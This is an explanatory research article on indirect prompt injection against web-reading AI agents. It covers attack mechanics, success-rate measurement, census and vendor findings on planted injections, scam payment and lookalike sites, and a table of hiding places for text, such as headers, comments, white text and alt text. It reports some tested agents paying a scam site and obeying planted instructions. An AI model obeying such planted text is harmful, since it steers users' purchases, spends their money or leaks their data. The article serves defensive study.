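# Indirect prompt injection through web pages and social posts, and how to simulate hostile content for AI agents

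## What indirect prompt injection is and why agents that read the web are open to it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text into a web page, email, product review or social post that a model used by someone else later reads. If the attack works, the model does something its user never asked for, such as recommending a particular shop or sending private files to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's system or any contact with the user.

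The attack matters most for AI agents because they may act on what they read on a hostile page, as well as give a bad answer as a chatbot might. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a mail client or a payment service. A web agent reads web pages and may also click, type or submit forms. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps a record of its work over many turns and changes its surroundings.

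For example, a user might ask a web agent to read a forum thread and recommend a laptop. In thirty-nine of the thread's forty replies, people describe their own laptops. Someone wrote the other reply to get AI readers to favour a certain model from a certain shop.

### How a stranger's text reaches the model

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an AI agent follows. At each step, the software sends the model a body of text called the context. At the start, the context holds only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and sets rules for the model's behaviour. The software adds the user's request and sends everything to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends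 the whole context back. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

In the laptop case, the first call might search the forum and the second might open the thread. The context then contains the developer's rules, the user's request and forty replies by strangers, and the model chooses its third call based on all of it. Nothing in the cycle ensures that this choice depends only on what the developer and the user wrote.

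The model receives this material as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same network layers process every token, regardless of how trusted its source is, so nothing in the architecture strictly separates instructions from data.

Security engineers often compare the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from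 the tokens so far, and it has no internal distinction like the one a database makes between a query and its contents. The article instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

Developers can put markers around fetched text, label it as untrusted or warn the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these practices as useful but not a hard security boundary. The markers and warnings are also tokens, and the model may not give them the weight the developer intended.

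Complete separation would also limit what an agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that a capable agent has to take some direction from what it reads, such as when it follows a link or learns how to use a programming interface from its documentation. If a reply in the laptop thread points to a table of battery tests, the user would want the agent to look at it. A blanket rule against acting on page content would therefore make the agent much less useful, but without one the model must judge each suggestion on its merits and will sometimes judge wrongly.

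### Direct and indirect injection

In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from an outside source that the system consults while serving an innocent user. This differs from direct prompt injection, where the user supplies the hostile text through the ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form as a mismatch of authority, because a forum poster has no right to direct the agent but the poster's words may still direct it.

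Direct and indirect prompt injection both differ from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its maker's rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) complains that people who confuse the terms tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. Indirect prompt injection usually harms the user instead.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. They argued that an attacker could place prompts in material a model was likely to retrieve, including websites and social media posts, and could use search engine optimisation to push a hostile page up the results. For controlled trials, they built a chat application on OpenAI models with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and memory, and prepared everything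 the tools returned in advance. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They were able to steer it with text in an HTML comment, which human visitors to the page do not see.

In the Bing trials, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but the same kind of prompt was not blocked when it arrived inside a web page. In most cases, the planted instructions stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation. Greshake and colleagues were demonstrating threats on the systems of early 2023, and their trials can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

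### Instructions, falsehoods and persuasion

An injection is a single piece of text planted to make an agent act against or outside its user's request. A poisoned post is a social post, comment or review that contains an injection or was otherwise written to steer agents. The hostile reply in the laptop thread could steer an agent in quite different ways.

It could give the agent an order, telling it to drop the comparison and name the attacker's laptop. Choi and colleagues express this case in symbols. Let *I* be the legitimate instructions, *T* the trusted data (such as the author name that the forum software attaches to a reply), *U* the untrusted data (such as the body of the reply) and *A* the attacker's addition to *U*. The order succeeds when

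LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*)).

In words, the model produces nearly the output it would have produced if the attacker's text had stood among the legitimate instructions.

The reply could instead contain a false statement and no order, such as a claim that the maker of a rival laptop has recalled it. Or it might disguise its origin, an attack that Choi and colleagues call agent data injection. The attacker imitates the punctuation and field names that separate items, so the model mistakes part of a stranger's comment for a separate comment by a moderator. *A* now joins *T* instead of *I* on the right-hand side of the formula. The agent keeps working for the user, but with forged facts. The imitation need not be exact, because language models, unlike conventional parsers, often accept delimiters that are slightly wrong. Across six models, the forgery worked in 31.3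 to 43.3 percent of tests on JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3 to 100 percent of tests on web page structure. Against the strongest agent defences in the study, orders succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. Defences that look for commands can therefore get excellent test results but still leave agents open to forged data.

Persuasion is harder to classify because it doesn't have to contain a command or a provable lie. The reply presents a bad action, signing in to the shop's price checker with an email account, as a normal first step in comparing prices properly. An agent that complies may still be trying to find the best laptop. Separating instructions from data would do little here, since the suggestion looks like the ordinary advice in the other thirty-nine replies.

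### When an injection becomes theft

How much damage the hostile reply can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data, and calls the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a means of communicating with the outside world

The ability to send data out is easy to overlook because it covers much more than email. An agent that can load a web address can send a stolen password to whoever runs the site by including it in the address. It can also do this by loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

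A web agent thus has two of the three almost by definition, because it reads text written by strangers and sends requests to servers they control. The laptop agent can be used to steal data once the user also connects it to a mailbox or lets it browse while signed in to personal accounts. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor that combined all three. A web page made to look like an integration guide for programmers contained hostile text in one-pixel type. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

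Data theft requires all three parts of the trifecta, but other harms do not. Skewing an agent's laptop recommendation requires only that the agent read untrusted content. Causing an unwanted purchase also requires a payment tool, but the agent doesn't have to send secrets to anyone.

### Five steps from post to harm

For the reply in the laptop thread to hurt the user, all of the following must happen.

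1. *Planted.* The attacker gets the text onto a page that agents may read. On a forum this takes little more than an account, although Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found it to be an uncommon route. Of 12,075 injections that they confirmed in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, 220 came from user contributions such as comments.
2. *Delivered.* The agent opens this thread and loads the portion that contains the reply. If it stops after the first page of replies, the attack may end there.
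3. *Preserved.* Software turns the page into text, markup or an image for the model, and the hostile words survive the conversion.
4. *Followed.* The words change the model's next choice in the direction the attacker wanted.
5. *Carried out.* The agent completes the action. For a recommendation, a final answer is enough. A purchase also needs a working shop page, a stored card and perhaps the user's approval.

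An attack harms the user only if every step in the chain succeeds, so the overall chance of harm is the product of five conditional probabilities. A test that pastes hostile text directly into the model's context skips the first three steps and measures only the rest.

### What a success rate counts

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt and as a success.

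Suppose a tester writes ten versions of the hostile reply and runs the laptop task twenty times with each, for 200 runs. In 80 runs the agent never loads the reply. In the other 120 it opens the attacker's link 30 times and signs in 12 times. The tester may report an attack success rate of 6 percent (sign-ins over all runs), 10 percent (sign-ins over runs that loaded the reply) or 25 percent (clicks over those same runs). If six of the ten versions led to at least one sign-in, the tester may also report 60 percent, the share of versions that worked at least once.

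WASP tests browsing agents on Reddit and GitLab pages, and its security set has 84 combinations of user task, attacker's task and format, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports two WASP rates, one for agents that turn towards the attacker's task at any point and one for agents that finish it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can complete WASP's standard user task, posting a set comment on an issue, without reading the issue description that contains the injection. Such a run stays in the denominator as a failed attack even though the agent never read the injection. The paper therefore substitutes a task in which the right comment depends on the description.

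Repeated attempts can raise the measured success rate even further. An attack that works with probability *p* on one try works at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98 percent at *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 392 from a published comparison of jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues had reported 89 percent success for their own method and 31 percent for a rival, but they used the best of 392 responses per goal for their method and only one response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates support a comparison only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly. Their cases are jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to injection.

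*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the average success rate of five attack tasks against agents rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The remaining fifth must therefore be largely cases that the agent resisted nearly every time, which the average doesn't show.

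In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, people attacked 13 leading models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* records at least one success against each. Counted by model, that is a 100% success rate, regardless of how many attempts each model took to break. Dziemian (2026), reporting for Gray Swan, instead divides successes by the total number of attempts, which was more than 272,000. That rate shows which models resist attacks better, though it also depends on how skilled the contestants were.

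Every such figure depends on a threat model, the assumptions a test makes about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to outside sources such as reviews and emails and knows the format in which the agent receives data, but cannot alter the agent, its system prompt or the user's request. Changing what the attacker knows can change the result greatly. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the attacks that came with a public benchmark, and the best of them succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model and tried them on user tasks they had held back, and the best of those succeeded 81 percent of the time.

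## What has been planted on the open web, by whom and for what purpose

The attackers in those tests were researchers and contestants. To learn what others have put on real pages, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reported the results in April 2026. Site operators had planted about four-fifths of the injections the team found, and many were meant to keep AI systems off a site or spoil the data they collected there. Attempts to steal data were very rare. Security companies that looked specifically for malicious pages found some, including a family of fake sites that ask visiting agents for money.

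### How the census worked

Running a detection model over a billion pages would have cost too much, so Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases. They collected known injection wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in alternative verbs, objects and identities until they had 3,963 distinct phrases. A typical one tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. An algorithm called Aho–Corasick can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass over a text. With it, fifty parallel processes took about four weeks to collect and search 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a single named site, such as forum.example.com.)

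The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers divided the matches and judged whether each text was meant to instruct a model or only described or quoted an attack. They labelled similar matches in groups and the rest individually, and cross-checked a sample of 200 from each reviewer's share. They confirmed 12,075 injections, 43 percent of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

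The reviewers made one exception for HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before a page, which browsers don't display. They accepted every match there, on the assumption that these phrases have no ordinary use in headers. The assumption is sensible, but at least 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed injections depend on it.

Khodayari and colleagues then queried Censys and Shodan, two search services that find internet-connected machines by scanning numerical addresses. This added 3,312 injections on 1,757 further hosts, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added injections help to show what kinds exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched both services only for machines that matched the phrases. The Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate the rate, which is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

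Most of the injections are copies or near-copies. After grouping texts that differ by only a few words, Khodayari and colleagues counted 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95 percent of all cases and 144 appear only once. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates rank high only because a single host repeats each of them on many pages. One of these four, which sends the model's user to a different website, accounts for 1,262 injections.

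Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appears on 1,018 hosts, about half the hosts in the combined collection. A header named X-LLM appears on almost the same number, 1,017, so a single operator or piece of server software may well be responsible for nearly all of them.

### What the planted text is for

Two researchers sorted the injections by purpose. A text could have more than one, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

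| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | The model produces rubbish or, in 157 cases, runs a destructive command |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | The model does not reuse personal details or copyrighted work |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | An AI visitor gives itself away |
| Unspecified override | 2,632 | 121 | The model drops its task, for no evident reason |
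| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | The model praises or cites a product, page or person |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The model reveals its system prompt or secrets such as access keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two often appear on the same host. The collection has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of the 1,864 hosts with disruptive text must also have data-protection text. One notice that they list under data protection begins with an instruction to output random numbers, the most common form of disruption, followed by a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author was presumably trying to protect a website from scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, so we can't assume that all 8,894 cases of disruption are attacks on the public.

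Bot identification usually works as a challenge. A form or job advert asks any AI that reads it to include a particular word in its reply, and the site's owner then looks for that word. Khodayari and colleagues counted 2,499 of these challenges and 598 honeypots, which ask the agent to do something no human visitor would. One honeypot asks the agent to request a certain address and send its model's name and the answer to a sum. Both methods are meant to protect the site, but they can harm the agent's user. For example, someone who had an agent write a job application could be turned down because the agent included the requested word.

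Reputation manipulation is the purpose closest to that of the hostile reply in the laptop thread. This category includes 1,040 injections that promote content or products, 502 demands for a positive review and 346 attempts to get links inserted. Another 542 are demands that the model cite a page as the authority on its subject, although nearly all of these seem to come from one host. Job applicants also use the technique, and 48 injections on 23 hosts praise a candidate to hiring software.

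The attempts at theft were few and crude. Of the thirteen, nine were instructions to reveal the model's system prompt and four were requests for secrets. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models a summarising task that included a sample of all these injections, and the models seldom followed them.

### Who planted it, and how long it stays

In the Common Crawl portion, site operators planted 9,731 of the 12,075 injections, or 80.6 percent. Another 2,124, or 17.6 percent, were in material that platforms host for other people, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. The remaining 220, or 1.8 percent, were in comments and similar user contributions.

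Counting hosts instead of injections changes the proportions. Operators' injections were on 179 hosts, those in hosted listings on 25, and those in user contributions on 81, or 28 percent of the affected hosts. The host count is the better guide to how often strangers plant text on sites they don't control, because an operator can add the same header to every page of a site with one setting, while a commenter plants text one comment at a time. By that count, strangers planted text on only about one host in 307,000.

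Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond the top 100,000. Job listing, web hosting and shopping sites were exceptions, with higher rates even among some popular sites. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively few injections.

To see how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they could retrieve, 93.1 percent contained an injection three months earlier, 77.3 percent six months earlier and 65.8 percent a year earlier.

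These figures overstate how long a typical injection survives. They cover only pages that had one in October 2025, so they leave out injections removed before then, and a single snapshot is more likely to catch a long-lived injection than a brief one. Injections looked less stable when the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, and 1,583 of the 4,608 placed in ordinary page elements were missing. Some had disappeared when a listing expired or a form changed, and some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page.

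### What security companies found

Google also scanned Common Crawl, but repeated the scan on several monthly editions. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, notices meant to deter AI readers, and some guidance they considered helpful, such as a request that summaries add relevant context. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never stops sending text.

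Google's count of malicious injections, which covers attempts at theft and destruction, grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers, but it published no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It describes most of what it saw as experiments or pranks by individual site authors, and it found no significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

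Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found more serious attempts in the company's own detection data. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injections, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. They repeated the same message in different encodings, languages and hiding places, presumably so that at least one version would get past a filter. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection of its kind on a real site, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

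Unit 42 describes twelve other cases. A site posing as a well-known betting company claimed in its footer to be the only trusted source. Others tried to make an agent subscribe to a paid plan, donate through a payment link, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A spa in Costa Rica wanted only favourable reviews. Of all Unit 42's detections, 28.6 percent aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 percent to destroy data and 9.5 percent to get past AI content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined, so these shares don't show how common such pages are.

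Unit 42 rates an injection's severity by the harm it would do if an agent with the necessary privileges obeyed it, so it rates an HTML element containing little more than an order to delete a database as critical. Google found similar deletion commands and thought them unlikely to work.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten cases found with a handful of trigger phrases. Two are attempts to get money, one through a donation link and the other through a $5,000 PayPal request. Unit 42 lists the same PayPal request, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice. Others are meant to make the model delete a backup folder, open a site's administration page or refuse to discuss the page. A consultant's site contains instructions for AI summarisers to credit him, recommend his services and keep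 mentioning cows.

Sewani interprets some of these more confidently than the evidence allows. He argues that the exact sum and payment steps in the PayPal case indicate that the injection was ready to use in an attack, but a prankster could write the same comment in a minute. The injection requesting an access key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so whoever wrote it may have been protecting a puzzle rather than targeting anyone.

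He also infers "organized tooling" because several unrelated sites use the same templates. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say that their data does not show coordination. Site owners can copy a joke or a deterrent from one another without coordinating. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google's team nor Forcepoint's found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

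### Two campaigns built to catch agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provides the clearest evidence of deliberate fraud. It describes two campaigns in which attackers tried to attract agents through search and steer them once they arrived.

The first campaign used a site disguised as the documentation for a fake Python library. The site's author filled the page with the library's name and terms that programmers search for when an installation fails, so that search engines would show it to people or agents looking for help.

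The attacker claimed on the page that the software was raising an error because it lacked a licence key, and that a developer licence cost $3.00. This claim appeared with a link to the payment company Stripe in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts that websites provide for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give such labelled fields more weight than ordinary page text. The attacker also placed a second copy of the instructions off-screen. The site offered payment in cryptocurrency too, about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet, and produced a fake key once the payment had gone through. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the attacker could also make money from programmers.

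Zscaler then built an agent with browsing and payment tools, told it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it with 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, but it ran in a sandbox with no real money. It paid when run with four of the models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

This figure, about 15 percent, is a share of models, and is weak evidence of how often any one model would pay. An agent in ordinary use might also have to ask its user before spending anything.

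It is unknown whether the site ever took money from a real agent. The wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount the site requested. That doesn't rule out card payments, which would not appear in the wallet. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits users set for their agents. The AI-generated summary of *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler's own report documents none.

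In the second campaign, someone registered a web address resembling that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site's title and metadata repeated terms such as "DeBank login", and its structured data named the real company's domain as the publisher. A hidden block near the bottom told language models to treat the site as DeBank's official home and rank it first for several searches, including one about whether DeBank was safe. It also told them to avoid the word "auction", the ending of the site's web address. The page was meant to get an assistant to send people there, and did not ask for a payment.

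Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank, and varied the web pages it gave them. No model accepted the fake site when the official one was among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was the only page. Comparing the fake with the official site helped both models avoid the mistake, but an agent that reads only the first search result can't make that comparison.

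### Manipulating search rankings to reach agents

Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that attackers could use search engine optimisation to bring a hostile page to a model. In the campaigns Zscaler reported, attackers first used keywords and metadata to influence whether a search engine showed the page to an agent, then used hidden instructions or false facts to influence the model reading the results. Search engine optimisation helps with delivery, the second step in the chain from post to harm, because the attacker does not have to wait for an agent to find the page by chance.

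Whether the first stage works depends on what the agent searches for. Ranking first for the name of an invented library is easy because no other page competes for it, but an agent would search for that name only if it had already seen it somewhere. That may have been GitHub, a code-sharing site where the attacker had a repository with the library's name. Outranking the real DeBank in a search for "DeBank" would be much harder, and Zscaler doesn't report how often the fake site did so.

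Legitimate businesses have started planting injections too. Google found an elaborate one in a site's text, meant to make AI assistants favour the business, that seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation product. If such products spread, an agent comparing laptops may encounter more planted text from ordinary shops than from thieves.

### Signs of criminal tooling

The repository that shared the fake library's name was one of ten under the same GitHub account, and all ten linked to websites with injections aimed at agents. Judging by their names, the others offered tools for tasks such as booking restaurants, automating visa applications, collecting royalty-free images and watching for new trainers to go on sale. People might well give such tasks to an agent, or build one to do them.

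The site linked from the trainer tool is the running-shoe shop in Unit 42's list. Unit 42 presented it as a single case, but Zscaler's findings show that it belongs to a series of sites with different cover stories and similar traps. This is better evidence of organised production than the shared phrases Sewani relied on, because the ten sites are linked through one account and not just by wording that anyone could copy. The evidence still covers only one operator, who may be a single person.

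Google expects more prompt injection on the open web. Its researchers argue that attackers used to find injection difficult and unreliable, but that agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and that attackers can use their own agents to automate the work.

### What the scans miss

Social media is the largest gap in this evidence. Google notes that Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google has left social media for a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues' figure of 1.8 percent for user contributions therefore applies to open forums, blogs and similar pages, and can't be extended to social feeds. The crawl may also miss some defensive injections, since site owners who plant text against AI scrapers may also disallow crawling.

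Pages behind a login are also missing, including customer-support systems and other private services where an agent may have access to someone's account. A malicious site can also recognise an AI agent and show a hostile page only to it, while everyone else, including Common Crawl, gets a harmless one. Neither scan would detect this. Khodayari and colleagues' text search also could not find injections inside images and would miss many that were encoded or written in languages other than English.

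Khodayari and colleagues searched largely for phrases that replace a model's task, so a high percentage of the injections they found were almost guaranteed to be of that kind. They report that 99 percent directly try to replace the task, and conclude that attackers seldom rely on subtle persuasion. Because of how they searched, their census is a lower limit for direct commands and provides very little evidence about subtler injections.

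The central claim of Zscaler's fake library was that a missing licence was causing an error and would cost $3.00 to fix. A page with only that claim could get past a phrase search, because it contains no order to ignore anything. So could a forum post falsely saying that a rival laptop had been recalled, because an honest post about a real recall might use exactly the same words.

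## How a web page becomes the text an agent reads

The third step in the chain from post to harm is converting the page into input for the model. An injection that survives this conversion may reach the model with no sign that it was invisible to human visitors.

After the headers, a web server sends the body of the page, usually as HTML. The HTML contains the page's words, programmers' comments, metadata for search engines, and tags that mark headings, links and images. A browser reads the HTML, runs any scripts, applies CSS styling rules, and draws the result, which is all that people see. The page representation, the form in which the page reaches the model, can come from any stage of this process.

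### Five representations

The simplest representation is plain text. A program called an extractor keeps the HTML's text nodes (the words between tags) and discards the tags. It doesn't apply CSS, so white text on a white background comes out as ordinary text, and so does text that the CSS tells browsers not to display. The extractor also drops comments and attributes because they aren't text nodes. Attributes are settings inside a tag, such as the alt text that describes an image to blind visitors.

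An agent that receives the HTML itself gets all of this material, including the comments and metadata. It may also get evidence that some content is hidden, since a tag can contain the styling rule that hides its contents. But many sites keep their styling in a separate file, so the HTML has only an uninformative label in place of the rule. A raw response is the same HTML preceded by the server's headers.

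A snapshot captures a page after a browser has loaded it. It is often an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers build for screen readers, in which each element has a role and a name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) shows a forum page as a numbered list that includes a search box, a link named "Log in" and a heading with a post's title. Browsers leave HTML comments and anything that the styling removes from display out of this tree, but they keep white text, transparent text and the alt text of images.

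A screenshot contains only what the browser drew, which rules out most hidden text, but a model can sometimes read things in an image that people miss. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, notes that very small type is hard for users to see but legible to models that accept images. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, reports a related weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik explains that the attacker puts barely visible text in an image. When the user takes a screenshot and asks Comet about it, Comet extracts the text and treats it as the user's own instructions.

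The result can also depend on when the software captures the page. The scam advertisement for "military" glasses that Palo Alto Networks found contains a script that waits, decodes an injection and inserts it off-screen. A tool that only downloads the HTML gets the encoded version, while a browser that waits long enough gets the decoded text. The page also draws words as pixels, which a text extractor can't read but image-reading software can.

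### A page with two prices

Suppose the laptop agent opens a shop page with a visible price of £900. The shopkeeper has also put a price of £600 in white text on the white background, hoping that shopping agents will rank the shop as the cheapest.

| Representation | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Price: £900. Price: £600. |
| HTML | `<p>Price: £900</p> <p style="color:white">Price: £600</p>` |
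| Raw response | The same HTML, after headers such as `Content-Type: text/html` |
| Snapshot | `StaticText 'Price: £900'`, `StaticText 'Price: £600'` |
| Screenshot | An image in which only £900 is legible |

A model that receives plain text or the snapshot gets two prices, with nothing to indicate which is true. A model that receives the HTML could infer that the second line may be invisible, but only if its input also shows that the background is white.

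Whether the second price reaches the model depends on where the shopkeeper hides it. The table below shows the usual result for each location, although individual tools differ.

| Hiding place | Plain text | HTML | Raw response | Snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text on white | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block removed from display | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comment | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
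| Alt text of an image | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response header | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Faint words inside an image | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes one person's trial of a similar page, run on his home system on 15 September 2026. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, with a subscription price of £52, and planted six instructions for AI readers, including one to tell him that the subscription was free. The instructions in a comment and in an image's alt text never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, though they had been placed in a block removed from display, in white type, in a one-pixel element and in a visible note.

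An extractor's output can differ from what a person sees even when the page contains no extra text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes malicious fonts in which the shape on the screen doesn't match the stored character. With such a font, a person could see the shop's only price as £900 while an extractor returns £600.

PDF files can also hide text. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, describes a PDF setting that draws letters with neither fill nor outline, making the text invisible but still selectable. Text placed outside the page boundary is also invisible, but some extraction tools miss it.

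### Where real injections hide

About 70 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in places that browsers don't display. They counted 7,887 in response headers, 1,996 in structured data, 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata. Headers contained just over half of all the confirmed injections, so an agent that doesn't read raw responses would not receive most of them.

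Many of the metadata injections are in Open Graph tags, which social networks and messaging services use to build link previews. An injection there could reach an agent that reads the preview in a feed without opening the page.

The other 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, they could still inspect 2,939 of these. Of those, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The visible ones make up 5 percent of all the injections in page elements and 8 percent of those the researchers could still inspect.

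The most common way of hiding text was low contrast with the background (2,397 cases). In 1,860 cases another element covered the text, and in 1,802 the text lay outside the visible part of the page. Tiny type (1,358) and tiny containers (851) were also common, and many pages combined several methods. Only 281 cases used the settings that remove an element from display, so most of this hidden text would probably remain in both a snapshot and plain text.

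Some of the injections counted as hidden may be visible to visitors. Khodayari and colleagues treated text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for comfortable reading, but text slightly below that ratio is faint but still visible. A visitor may also be able to scroll to some of the text outside the visible area.

Palo Alto Networks' detections suggest that visible injections are much more common. In its summary of that research, HEAL Security reports that 37.8 percent of cases used visible text, typically in a page footer, and 19.8 percent used text in HTML attributes. These figures aren't directly comparable with the census, partly because the census includes thousands of injections in headers. They also depend on what counts as visible, since text in a footer is technically visible even if hardly anyone reads that far.

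### A test with four representations

To test how much the representation matters, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from their collection, each on a page where they had found it. They converted every page into plain text, HTML, a raw response and a snapshot, and asked 13 models to summarise each version, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every output and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

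| Representation | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Followed, leaving out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The errors make the comparison harder to interpret. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and many exceeded the amount of text a model could accept. A model that fails to answer can't follow an injection, but that doesn't show it would have resisted one. Leaving out the failed runs barely narrows the gap, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. This doesn't fully correct for the errors, though, because small models were the most sensitive to long inputs and also the most likely to follow injections.

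The three small models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), followed 8 percent of injections in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4 and 3.4 percent. Small models accounted for 50 of the 81 successful injections in the whole test. The published rates imply that the larger models accounted for only a handful of the successes outside plain text.

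Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to structural cues. HTML can show that a sentence is in a comment or a hidden block, whereas plain text makes it look like part of the article. This explanation is plausible, but the test can't isolate the effect of those cues, because HTML also surrounds the injection with far more material. It fits snapshots less well, since an accessibility tree normally records neither colour nor type size. Injections may have succeeded less often in snapshots partly because snapshots leave some of them out.

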